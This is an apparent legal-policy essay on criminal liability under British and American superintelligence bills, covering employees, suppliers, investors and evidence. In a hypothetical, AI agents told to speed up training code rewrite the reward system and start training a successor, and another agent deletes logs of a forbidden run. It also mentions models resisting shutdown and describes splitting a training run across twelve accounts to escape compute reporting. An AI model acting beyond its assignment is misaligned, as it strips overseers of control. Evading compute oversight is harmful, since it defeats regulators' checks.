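An employee could be guilty of another person's offence under section 22 of the British draft. The section treats any individual as having committed the offence too if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for it, or if they participate in activities that constitute or contribute to it. It doesn't mention intention or knowledge.

The accused has a defence only if he shows that he did not intend to take part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence, that he could not reasonably have known he was doing so, and that he took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This is a reverse burden, meaning that the accused has to prove these points rather than the prosecution having to disprove them. He would normally have to show that each was more likely than not to be true.

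A programmer might honestly believe that he is speeding up a search engine, and never read the page on the company's internal website that describes the real project. He has no criminal intention, but if a jury decides that he could reasonably have known what he was working on, his defence fails and section 17 makes him liable to life imprisonment, even though his only fault was a lack of curiosity. The defence also fails if the jury thinks it equally likely that a reasonable programmer would or would not have found the page, although that much doubt would lead to an acquittal in an ordinary trial.

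Even a person who could not reasonably have known must show that he took all reasonable steps. Because the draft lists these steps as a separate requirement, a prosecutor could argue that everyone on an AI project should at least ask what it is for. A sensible judge might still say that no steps were needed if nothing looked suspicious.

British law on nuclear weapons already punishes some people who did not know they were helping to make one but should have known. Section 47 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 covers a person who facilitates the making of a nuclear weapon "knowing or having reason to believe" that the act has that effect, and the maximum sentence is life. The prosecution has to prove that the accused had reason to believe it, whereas Section 22 would make the accused prove that they did not.

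The courts would probably soften this burden. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with two kilograms of cocaine in a bag said he had not known it contained drugs. The statute required him to prove this, and the maximum sentence was life. Most of the House of Lords judges thought that, under the Human Rights Act, he should only have to point to some evidence of his ignorance. The prosecution would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

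*Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) shows that the courts do not always do this. The Lords left a man found drunk in his parked car with the full burden of proving that he had been unlikely to drive. The offence was minor, and he knew his own plans better than anyone. In a case they decided at the same time, about membership of a banned terrorist group, they reduced the burden by three votes to two, partly because the offence could cover people who had done nothing blameworthy.

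Section 22 looks much more like the drugs and terrorism cases. A government lawyer could reply that employees know best what they intended and what checks they made, especially on a secret project. That is a fair point about intention and reasonable steps, but it is weaker for what someone could reasonably have known, because prosecutors can investigate which documents and meetings were open to that person.

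If the burden of proof moved to prosecutors, they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the programmer was careless, but carelessness would still be enough for a life sentence. A court might go further and interpret "participates" to mean knowing participation, since English judges presume that serious crimes require a guilty mind. The wording of the defence makes that difficult, because a defence of reasonable ignorance would be unnecessary if the offence already required knowledge. Parliament could avoid the problem by requiring prosecutors to prove that a participant knew of the project's forbidden aim or was aware of the risk.

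### Five people on a secret project

Suppose a chief executive wants to build a system that will take over the company's AI research and eventually surpass people at almost everything. He tells two directors, but everyone else hears that the project is an internal coding tool. The training run uses 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations while the American pause is in force.

A training engineer has been told to make the model choose and run its own experiments without asking anyone. She strongly suspects the real aim, and skips the meeting where her manager offered to explain it, so that she can say she never knew. A data labeller at an outside contractor ranks answers to questions about breaking into networks without knowing who the client is. A cluster operator keeps the chips running and knows how much computing the run has used, but not what the run is for.

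A safety evaluator tests the model and finds that it can design a better successor without help. She recommends stopping, but the chief executive refuses. She stays to test later versions because she hopes to change his mind.

| Person | English law without section 22 | With section 22 | American bill and 18 USC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Guilty of the main offence | Same | Guilty as a decision-maker |
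| Training engineer | Probably guilty of the main offence | Same, with no realistic defence | Guilty as an accomplice, if the bill lets prosecutors charge ordinary staff |
| Data labeller | Not guilty | At risk | Not guilty |
| Cluster operator | Not guilty | At risk | Possibly an accomplice to breaking the pause |
| Safety evaluator | Uncertain | Probably guilty, unless a reporting scheme protects her | Uncertain |

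The engineer's instructions match the British draft's description of automated AI research, so she commits that offence herself by following them on purpose, and prosecutors probably don't need to show that she was anyone's accomplice. In the United States, her suspicion and the missed meeting satisfy both parts of the *Global-Tech* test. American prosecutors would still have to show that the prison terms apply to an employee below the decision-makers.

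*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in Reason about the introduced text, discusses the reckless offence in connection with policymakers at federally chartered AI companies, which also suggests that the offence covers people well above the engineer. Her lawyer could rely on *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use conspiracy law to punish a woman for agreeing to her own transport across state lines when Congress had chosen not to punish such women under the main offence. In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to foreign bribery. Whether this reasoning protects employees under the American bill would depend on how clearly Congress had meant to spare them. Even if it didn't protect them, the engineer could be harder to convict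 than her boss, because the bill punishes him for recklessness, while convicting her as an accomplice requires proof that she intended the crime.

The labeller has committed no crime under ordinary accomplice law, because she does not know about the project or its aim. Under section 22, however, she has contributed to the project, and she would have to explain why she did not ask who wanted answers to questions about breaking into networks, even though contract labellers rarely get the chance to ask. A jury would probably sympathise, but the draft does not protect her from being charged.

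A cluster operator may know nothing about superintelligence but see on his screen that a training run has passed 10²⁵ operations. If training above that level is a crime during the pause, he knows the essential fact, and ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. A computing threshold is fairer to executives because it is easy to check, but it also means that much more junior staff have the knowledge that makes them accomplices.

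The evaluator may have the weakest defence, although her motives are better than the engineer's or the executive's. The company learns from her tests which versions work, and she knows this. Under English accomplice law she could cite *Gillick* (1985), in which the House of Lords thought that a doctor who prescribed contraception to a girl under 16 for sound medical reasons would not be helping her partner to commit a sexual offence. An American jury might likewise doubt that she intended the crime to succeed. Motive matters less under section 22. She cannot prove ignorance because she knows what the project is, which leaves her in a worse position than a labeller who never looked into it.

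### Leaving the project and following orders

Resigning would not necessarily clear the evaluator. In English law, a helper can withdraw before the crime takes place by clearly telling the others, and may have to do more if the help is already in use. The offence in the British draft starts with the first forbidden activity, so it may already have taken place by the time an employee understands the project. Leaving would mainly prevent further offences, since each day of continued activity counts as a new one.

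Under American law, someone who resigns on learning the truth about the work is in a stronger position than someone who knowingly joined a conspiracy and left later, because she lacked the necessary knowledge while she was helping. A person who joined knowingly is still guilty of conspiring after she leaves. Withdrawing limits her responsibility for what the others do next, but the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2013) that the defendant must prove the withdrawal.

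An order from a manager is no defence to an ordinary crime in either country. Duress requires a threat of death or serious injury, so the threat of losing a job, or a work visa that depends on it, would not count. Following orders could still affect the sentence, because the British draft requires judges to consider an offender's role and level of control. An assurance from the company's lawyer would help an employee show that she took reasonable steps, but it would not excuse her if the lawyer misread the Act.

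### Safety research and the case for narrower liability

Researchers who study dangerous abilities have to create or measure them. For example, they may train a small model to deceive its users to learn how to detect deception. By documenting the danger more clearly, they also produce more evidence against themselves. A broad participation offence could therefore drive safety staff out of the companies that most need them, while less cautious colleagues stay.

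Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be, because no such law exists. The OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the American bill evidently did not see it as a threat to his work. But his endorsement is weak evidence about section 22, because the American prison terms seem unlikely to apply to most safety staff. The British testers of image generators, who feared prosecution for their checks, are a closer parallel.

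Section 23 of the British draft requires ministers to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution does not deter people from disclosing accidental results, and section 24 gives some whistleblowers immunity. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but ministers would have six months to set up these schemes, so the protection could arrive after the Act takes effect. Self-reporting would also protect only people who could show that they had taken prescribed precautions. It would not cover a researcher who deliberately trained a model to hack, because that result would not be accidental.

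The department proposed in the American bill would supervise safety work to remove dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate. That is a reasonable basis for licensing independent research too. A promise by prosecutors not to charge researchers would be quicker but less secure. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its lawyers not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a later administration can withdraw such a policy without changing the law.

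Limiting prison to decision-makers would protect most researchers. Executives choose the aim, see the whole project and can stop it. The British draft already has a workable definition of decision-makers, which covers directors, including people who act as directors without the title, and anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the activities. The draft uses this definition only for sentencing, but Parliament could move it into the offence. Parliament could do so without adopting the stricter American rule under which some corporate officers are liable because of their position alone.

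There are serious arguments for extending personal liability to employees below management. Engineers with the right experience in training models are scarce, so a project may fail if enough of them refuse to work on it, and personal liability gives them a reason to refuse. It also lets prosecutors offer leniency to a junior employee who can testify against the executives. Both arguments depend on the employee knowing enough to refuse or testify, so they support punishing an engineer who understands the project, or deliberately avoids understanding it, but not a data labeller who doesn't know what the work is for. The better rule is probably to require recklessness for people in charge and knowledge, including wilful blindness, for everyone else, with an exemption for authorised safety research.

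### When AI agents do the research

All of this assumes that people do most of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reports. The estimate is of how much AI speeds up the work, and doesn't establish who decides what to do next. A company could double its pace while people still approved every experiment, or it could hand the decisions to AI and gain very little speed.

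An AI agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, cannot commit an offence under either bill. The British draft defines a person to include companies and other bodies capable of legal liability, but no British law gives AI systems that status. This creates a gap in section 22, which makes people liable for contributing to an offence by "another person". If an agent does the forbidden work, prosecutors must first find a human or company that has committed the offence. A researcher also cannot conspire with software, so someone running a thousand agents alone could avoid liability for conspiracy.

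Liability is easy to establish when a researcher tells AI agents to build a better successor, because she is using them as tools and her own intention is enough. Laura Gallagher, a disputes lawyer at Pinsent Masons, made a similar point about civil liability when she told the firm that businesses will not avoid responsibility by blaming the technology.

A manager who only permits AI agents to do prohibited research is harder to hold liable. English courts have convicted a pub landlord as an accomplice for letting customers drink after hours, but those customers were committing an offence and the agents are not, so prosecutors would have to treat the manager as the main offender. Suppose he gives agents access to the training cluster, learns that they are choosing their own research goals, and leaves the access in place. The draft's reckless offence would probably cover him, because running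 the agents is an activity and he has gone ahead with it despite a risk he knows about. The separate offence of automated AI research would require proof that he intended the agents to work with that much autonomy.

Suppose he never checks. On Friday he assigns the agents to make some training code faster, and by Monday they have rewritten the reward system and started training a successor. He cannot fix this by approving their methods on Monday, because approval counts under the draft only if it is given before each material stage. But he did not intend automated AI research, and English criminal law punishes a failure to act only where there is a duty to act. The draft defines "action" to include omissions, but the main offences use the word "activities", so the definition may not help prosecutors.

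Prosecutors would do better to focus on the manager's decision on Friday to assign the work without supervision. That decision could itself be reckless if it already carried a substantial risk that a reasonable manager would have considered. If the risk became apparent only on Monday, prosecutors could use *R v Miller* (1983), in which a squatter fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and then done nothing about it. By the same reasoning, a manager who discovered the new training run and left it going would face a much greater risk of conviction than one who stopped it.

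Human supervision would matter less under the American bill. According to Reason, the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one listed precursor trait, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A company could break that rule by keeping such a model, even if people approved everything it did. Casar has described the target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", but "greatly accelerate" would also cover a model that makes human researchers much faster. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories develop today, because its sponsors say that current models can automate research. An executive who had read METR's estimate would find it hard to claim that he was unaware of the risk.

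Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could attract some Republicans. Reason reports that the September text uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A narrower bill could combine the British and American approaches by requiring a named manager to approve each stage of automated research after a genuine review, and by punishing a manager who knowingly lets agents continue without one. Prosecutors could then examine a specific manager's decision, even if agents had written all the code.

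## Suppliers, funders and publishers who help a banned project

A company that runs a banned project depends on outsiders. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a data centre and a lot of money, and it may draw on other people's published research. Cutting off these supplies could stop a project that investigators can't find. But most suppliers sell the same things to many lawful customers and often know little about what any one customer is doing.

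### Why a separate support offence

American accomplice law is poorly suited to suppliers who don't care what their customers do. *Rosemond* requires an accomplice to intend the crime, so a supplier who knows what the customer is doing can argue that he only intended to make a sale. The Supreme Court left that argument open in a footnote about a gun dealer who sells to a known criminal and doesn't care how the buyer will use the gun. Prosecutors must also show that somebody committed the main crime, which makes it hard to use accomplice charges to stop a project early.

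A support offence avoids both problems by making the supply itself a crime. Prosecutors have to prove what the supplier provided and what he knew, but not that he wanted the project to succeed, that his chips made any difference to it, or that it ever produced a forbidden system.

English law has less need for such an offence. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator let an overloaded lorry leave a colliery although he knew that driving it on the road would be illegal. The High Court held the Board guilty as an accomplice, and one judge added that a supplier's indifference to the crime is no defence. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also punishes people who help while believing that a crime will follow, even if it never does. ControlAI's draft goes further. Its main offence covers reckless facilitation, so a cloud company could commit the same crime as the developer.

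### The American models

Two statutes on material support are central to American terrorism prosecutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support*. They define support the same way but differ in what the supplier must know.

Section 2339A of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* of the U.S. Code defines material support as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service". Its examples include money, training, expert advice, communications equipment, facilities and staff, and it exempts only medicine and religious materials. Chips, cloud computing, a loan and a set of training data would all count. Training must teach a specific skill rather than general knowledge, so a workshop that showed one company how to keep 30,000 chips working in step would count, but a university course on machine learning probably would not. Expert advice means advice based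 on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge, which would include almost any advice an AI laboratory would pay for.

Under section 2339A of the U.S. Code, the supplier must know or intend that somebody will use the support to prepare for or commit a listed crime, such as one involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Liability under section 2339B, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, depends on who receives the support. The supplier must know that the government has designated the organisation as terrorist or that the organisation engages in terrorism, but need not know what it will do with the support. Congress justified this rule by finding that such groups are "so tainted by their criminal conduct" that any contribution helps them commit crimes.

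The leading case on section 2339B is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American supporters of the Kurdistan Workers' Party in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka wanted to teach the Kurdish group to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. They argued that helping through speech alone should be a crime only if the helper intended to further terrorism. The Court disagreed, six to three, reasoning that even peaceful help frees up resources for violence and makes a group look more legitimate. Justice Breyer, dissenting, would have required proof that the helpers knew or intended that their speech would assist the group's unlawful acts.

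A third statute, section 832 in the U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022), punishes anyone who "willfully participates in" a foreign terrorist power's programme for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or who knowingly gives material support to such a programme. A foreign terrorist power is either a designated terrorist organisation or a country the US government has listed as a state sponsor of terrorism. A plan to develop a weapon counts as a programme, so a supplier can be guilty before anyone has built anything.

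| Law | Who or what receives the support | What the supplier must know | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A | Anyone preparing or committing a listed crime | That the support is for such a crime, unless the supplier intends this | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| Section 2339B | A designated foreign terrorist organisation | The designation, or the group's terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
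| Section 832 | A weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power | That the support is going to such a programme, on the natural reading | 20 years |
| British draft, section 7(1)(b) | Development of ASI by anyone | Nothing for certain; recklessness about the risk is enough | Life |

### What an AI ban would have to change

To extend these statutes from terrorist organisations to AI projects, Congress would first have to decide who designates a project as prohibited. The Secretary of State designates terrorist organisations, which can then ask a court to review the decision. For AI, the obvious choice is the new department proposed in the American bill, with a similar right to judicial review.

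Designation would not help much against a secret project, because the department can't list a project it hasn't found. Section 2339A is a better model for those cases. Congress could add the AI ban to that section's list of crimes, and a supplier who knew of the forbidden use would be guilty without any designation. A public list would be more useful for projects abroad, and for a company that keeps buying chips while it fights a closure order in court. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary can already order a developer to suspend its work. Parliament could require her to send a copy of that order to the developer's suppliers, so that they could not easily deny knowing about it, and make it a crime to keep supplying the project after receiving the copy.

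The designation should probably cover a programme, as in section 832, and not a whole organisation. A large AI company may have millions of lawful users, so a finding that every contribution to it is tainted would be hard to defend. A law that covered the whole company would make even the caterer at its head office a criminal. Still, the Supreme Court's argument about freeing up resources applies well to computing, because a company that rents chips for its chatbot can move its own chips to the banned project. Congress could address this by forbidding anyone to supply AI chips or cloud computing to any part of the company, while letting it buy everything else.

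A ban on helping these projects also raises a constitutional problem, because the most obvious targets are American companies. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting foreign terrorist groups in *Holder*, it relied on the government's expertise in foreign affairs and said it was not suggesting that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations. This matters most for advice and teaching, which are speech. A ban on selling chips to a domestic project would be much easier to defend.

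An AI ban would also need new exemptions. Helton's *Construction of a Terrorist Under the Material Support Statute* describes section 2339B as a problem for humanitarian groups because it covers helpers who do not intend to facilitate terrorism. Outside safety testers would be in a similar position under an AI ban. Section 2339B lets the Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, approve training, expert advice or staff for a designated group, and the same procedure could work for testers. An AI statute should also contain its own definitions. Section 832 borrows some from other laws, and Congress has since repealed one of the provisions it cites and renumbered another.

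### How courts have dealt with suppliers

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in the textile industry, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, which Saddam Hussein's forces used against Iranians and Kurds. Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for textiles. A court in The Hague did not believe him, and in December 2005 it sentenced him to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. An appeal court increased the sentence to 17 years, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months because the case had lasted so long. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove that he knew of the regime's genocidal intent.

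The van Anraat case shows that a court can convict the supplier of a product with innocent uses. But the crimes he aided had killed thousands of people, and Dutch police arrested him only in 2004, 16 years after the gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Under an ASI ban, prosecutors would have to intervene when the shipments started and would have no victims to show the court.

The United States has recently prosecuted people accused of smuggling AI chips. It began restricting exports of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who ran a small California company, ALX Solutions, with illegally exporting Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars. In November it charged four people in Florida, alleging that they had sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China and had tried to send more advanced ones. According to the indictment,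 they used a front company that claimed to be in the property business.

The following month, the department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Hsu had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and he faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors alleged that an associate's workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China. They alleged that the scheme involved $2.5 billion in sales to a company in South-East Asia, and that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

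Prosecutors in these cases could use false labels, front companies and shipping records to show that the defendants knew they were breaking the law, without having to find out what anyone trained on the chips. Singapore similarly charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. A ban on ASI would be easier to enforce if it also made such deception a crime, because it is much easier to prove that someone lied on a customer form than that they facilitated superintelligence.

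The quantities varied greatly in importance. If each A100 performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 400 of them would take more than six years to reach the American threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At about $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy more than 5,000 newer chips, which could reach the threshold in about two months. A support offence for AI should take account of this difference, at least when judges set the sentence.

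Export controls also change with foreign policy. On the day the Justice Department announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Jurors may find it hard to see a sale as a serious crime if the government has since begun to license similar sales.

### Hawley's decoupling bill

U.S. Senator Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in January 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill is relevant because it would set different penalties for suppliers, researchers and investors, although it would not prohibit AI development within the United States.

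The bill would prohibit importing AI technology from China and exporting it to China. Anyone who wilfully violated this ban, or aided and abetted a violation, would face the criminal penalties in the Export Control Reform Act, which are up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Using existing export penalties is convenient because prosecutors and companies already know how they work.

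The bill would also forbid American persons to intentionally carry out AI research in China or with a Chinese university, company or government body, or to aid and abet such research. Violators would face a fine of up to $1 million for an individual or $100 million for an organisation, and would lose federal contracts and grants. The bill sets no prison term, but it would add the offence to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, so a permanent resident who wrote a paper with a colleague in Beijing could face deportation.

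An ASI ban could borrow the Senate bill's penalties but should avoid its definitions. The bill defines AI to include any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover a spreadsheet. Suppliers can reasonably learn to recognise AI chips, but not every product that might help someone make a decision.

### What cloud providers would have to record and report

Section 12 of ControlAI's draft relies mainly on records instead. The Home Secretary could designate anyone who produces, supplies or controls AI computing power in the UK as a regulated provider, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national supply. A designated provider would have to keep a register of its customers, including how much computing power each one gets and what it is for, "so far as is known to the provider". It would also have to file regular returns showing its total capacity,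 each large customer's share and any material change in how computing power is allocated.

Every provider, designated or not, would have to tell the Home Secretary if it knew or suspected that a customer was using its computing power in connection with an offence under the Act. The Home Secretary would have to publish guidance on the warning signs. A provider that failed in any of these duties without a reasonable excuse would face a civil penalty. The draft sets no maximum, but the penalty would have to be proportionate and reflect how far the failure could foreseeably have contributed to the risk of ASI.

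The weakest part is the wording about customers' purposes, because a provider that never asks what its customers are doing has nothing to write in the register. The draft also doesn't require providers to check identities or look for links between accounts. The Home Secretary could designate a laboratory that owns its data centre, because it controls computing power, but it has no customers to register and so would report little except its total capacity. Inspectors can visit such a laboratory, as ControlAI would probably point out, but they would arrive with less information about the largest developers than about firms that rent computing power.

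### A training run split across twelve accounts

Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 AI chips in Britain and must report any customer that uses more than 5% of them. A developer wants to hide a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. It sets up twelve companies, each of which rents 2,500 chips for 30 days and describes its work as "machine learning".

Each account uses 2.5% of the provider's capacity, so none of them appears in the returns as a large customer. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, each account performs about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the month, roughly a quarter of the American threshold. Together the twelve accounts use 30% of the provider's chips and perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold, but the register's entries show almost none of this, even though each entry is accurate.

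The provider could still notice that separate customers were training one model together. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, so there would be heavy traffic between customers that claim to be unrelated. Their accounts might also start and stop at the same time, or pay from related bank accounts. The provider could see all of this without reading the customers' data. If nobody there noticed, the provider would probably owe no penalty, because it had recorded everything the draft requires.

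Suppose a network engineer sees the traffic and tells her manager. Under English case law, a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. That is a low standard, but the provider must suspect an offence under the Act, and the customers may only be hiding a lawful product from competitors. If official guidance named linked accounts as a warning sign, the provider would find it much harder to say it suspected nothing.

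At £2 per chip per hour, the twelve accounts bring in about £43 million a month. If the manager tells the engineer to stop looking because he doesn't want to lose that money, a court might treat the manager as wilfully blind. He would also risk prosecution for recklessly facilitating the development of ASI. An American prosecutor using a law like section 2339A would have to prove that he knew of the forbidden use or was wilfully blind to it. During the pause, it might be enough to prove he knew that the accounts were working on one model and that their total exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

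The draft is least clear about what a provider should do after it reports a customer. Closing the accounts would warn the customer, who may move the model elsewhere, but keeping them open means supplying a project that the provider suspects of a serious crime. British money-laundering law solves a similar problem for banks. A bank that reports a suspicion can ask for permission to proceed, and the authorities have seven working days to refuse. If they refuse, the bank must wait another 31 days, which a court can extend. Tipping off the customer is also a crime. The draft has no such procedure and should adopt one, probably with shorter deadlines, because a training run can finish within a month.

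Under the U.S. Code, a bank that discovers it is holding a terrorist organisation's money must hold on to it and tell the Treasury, or pay a civil penalty of at least $50,000. A similar law could require a cloud company to preserve a suspicious customer's stored model and block attempts to copy it off the company's servers.

A more careful developer would divide the work among several cloud companies, so that none of them saw all the traffic. Training over long distances is slower because the sites can exchange less data, but this is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method, DiLoCo, that cut communication between groups of machines about 500-fold, although they tested it only on small models. Only a government that compared several providers' registers would have a good chance of spotting such a project, and it would first have to work out who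 was behind the front companies.

### Ordinary goods and civil claims

The Supreme Court has long treated ordinary and restricted goods differently. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), it refused to treat people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as part of the distillers' conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conspiracy conviction of a company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The company knew that the law restricted morphine, and the size of the orders showed that the doctor was selling it illegally. By that reasoning, a shop that sells a laboratory its office computers should be safe from conspiracy charges, but a distributor that ships 30,000 AI chips to an unknown company with no data centre could face them.

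Victims who sue a supplier have a harder task than a prosecutor in a material support case. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding the attack by letting the group use their platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, even though the companies knew about this use. The family had to show that the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack itself, and general help to the organisation was not enough. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant that gave less help would have to be more obviously at fault to be liable.

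A supplier could therefore be guilty of providing material support but owe the victims nothing for aiding a particular attack, even though civil claims are usually easier to prove than crimes. This is because section 2339B punishes risky support whatever happens afterwards, while a civil claim for aiding compensates a particular person for a particular injury.

The cloud company in the example would be in a weaker position than Twitter, which offered the same service to everyone and paid little attention to most of its users. A provider that negotiates a contract for thousands of chips, assigns engineers to the customer and offers a discount has a much closer relationship with that customer. Breaking a duty to report would count against the company but might not be enough to make it liable, because the Court thought that even a duty to remove the group's accounts would not have turned Twitter's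 inaction into substantial help. In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning when it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by failing to control rogue dealers.

### Investors who know little

Investors differ even more in what they know. A venture capital firm that leads a funding round may read the research plan and take a seat on the board. A pension fund may own shares in the same company only because they are in a stock market index. If the fund bought its shares on an exchange, its money went to the previous owner, not to the company.

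The American law on financing terrorism, section 2339C of the U.S. Code, suggests a reasonable standard for investors who put new money into a project. Under that law, a funder must intend or know that someone will use the money for terrorism, but prosecutors need not prove that anyone did. An AI version would cover a backer who gave money for a forbidden training run, even if the police stopped the run before anyone spent the money.

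Hawley's bill would cover existing investments as well as new ones. It would forbid Americans to lend to certain Chinese AI companies, or to knowingly hold or manage an interest in them, including through a chain of ownership or a derivative. The ban would apply to companies linked to the Chinese military, surveillance or human rights abuses. Investors would get a year to sell, which is fair to people who bought lawfully. But an index fund would need an official list to know which companies to sell, and the bill does not provide one.

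The British draft does not mention passive shareholders. Under section 38, a court deciding whether someone materially influenced a project may consider their role in "governance, approval or funding decisions", which fits a venture capital firm much better than a pension fund. Parliament could make this clearer by applying the facilitation offence only to those investors who know of the forbidden work or have the power to approve it.

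### Published research and open model weights

A researcher who publishes a better training method may help a banned project more than any investor, without ever hearing of the project. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most such publication. Section 2339B does not prohibit independent advocacy, even if it benefits a terrorist group, and the Supreme Court treated that limit as important in *Holder*. A scientist who posts a paper for everyone is acting independently, but one who explains the same method to a banned project's engineers at their request is giving them expert advice.

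In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no access to classified documents and worked largely from public sources and interviews. The judge granted a preliminary injunction because he thought that wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. Six months later, the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so the case is weak authority for or against blocking the publication of dangerous technical information.

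Courts have also considered whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program that export rules treated as a weapon. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held 2–1 that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed.

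Model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves, look more like the DVD program. Nobody can read them and learn from them the way programmers do with source code. Researchers do study them, so a court might still give some protection to publishing them. The question remains open, and export rules have so far avoided it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

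British law gives publishers less protection. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that are necessary for national security, so judges could accept a ban on releasing some models. However, the draft has no exemption for published research. A paper on getting AI systems to design experiments might count as an activity "designed to" facilitate ASI, so even a careful author could face legal action.

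An American law on bomb-making instructions, 18 USC 842(p), offers a more precise rule. It makes it a crime to publish such instructions with the intention that someone use them for a violent federal crime, or to give them to a particular person while knowing that this person plans one. A similar rule for AI would not cover ordinary papers, but it would cover an expert who knowingly coached a banned project. It would not cover open weights, because a developer can release a dangerous model to everyone without wanting anyone to misuse it. Weights need a separate rule based on what the model can do in tests, and it must apply before release because the developer cannot take the model back once people have copied it. Such a rule would also be more likely to survive a challenge in an American court than a ban on papers, because it would restrict a working tool and leave researchers free to explain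 how they built it.

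## Destroying records, and how evidence reaches prosecutors

Most of the offences in the two bills depend on what a suspect knew, and the best proof of that is usually in files the suspect or the company controls. Someone who faces 20 years or life in prison has a strong reason to delete them. Prosecutors therefore need records that survive, or insiders willing to talk.

### What proves a forbidden training run

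The software that assigns chips to jobs records where each job ran and for how long, and an investigator can use those logs to estimate the total number of computing operations. The code history shows who changed the training program and when. Developers also save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so they can restart after a fault. A checkpoint is the best evidence of the model's abilities, because an expert can load it months later and test what the model could do when it was saved.

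| Record | What it can prove | How easily it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Computing logs | The size and date of the run | Easily on the developer's own machines, where software often overwrites old logs; a cloud provider has its own usage data and bills |
| Code history | Who built what, and when | An administrator can rewrite the main copy, but engineers' laptops often hold others |
| Checkpoints | What the model could do at each stage | Easily, since few people outside the project have copies |
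| Evaluation results | That the company had a warning | Easily inside the company; outside testers may keep their own |
| Messages and plans | What people knew and intended | Often automatically, though a recipient may have kept a copy |

A missing checkpoint proves little on its own, because companies routinely delete old checkpoints to save space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a checkpoint that can restart training takes up several times more. Messages take up almost no space, so a company that deletes them after a day needs some other explanation, such as protecting trade secrets.

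Deleting records harms some prosecutions more than others, depending on the offence. Computing logs might almost be enough to prove a breach of the American pause, because it sets a numerical limit. Under the British draft, prosecutors would probably also need messages, plans or a witness to prove that someone intentionally developed ASI.

AI agents make this harder. An agent told to free up storage might delete the logs of a forbidden run without any person meaning to hide them, and the main offences of destroying evidence all require a person to have had that intention.

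### What counts as obstruction in American law

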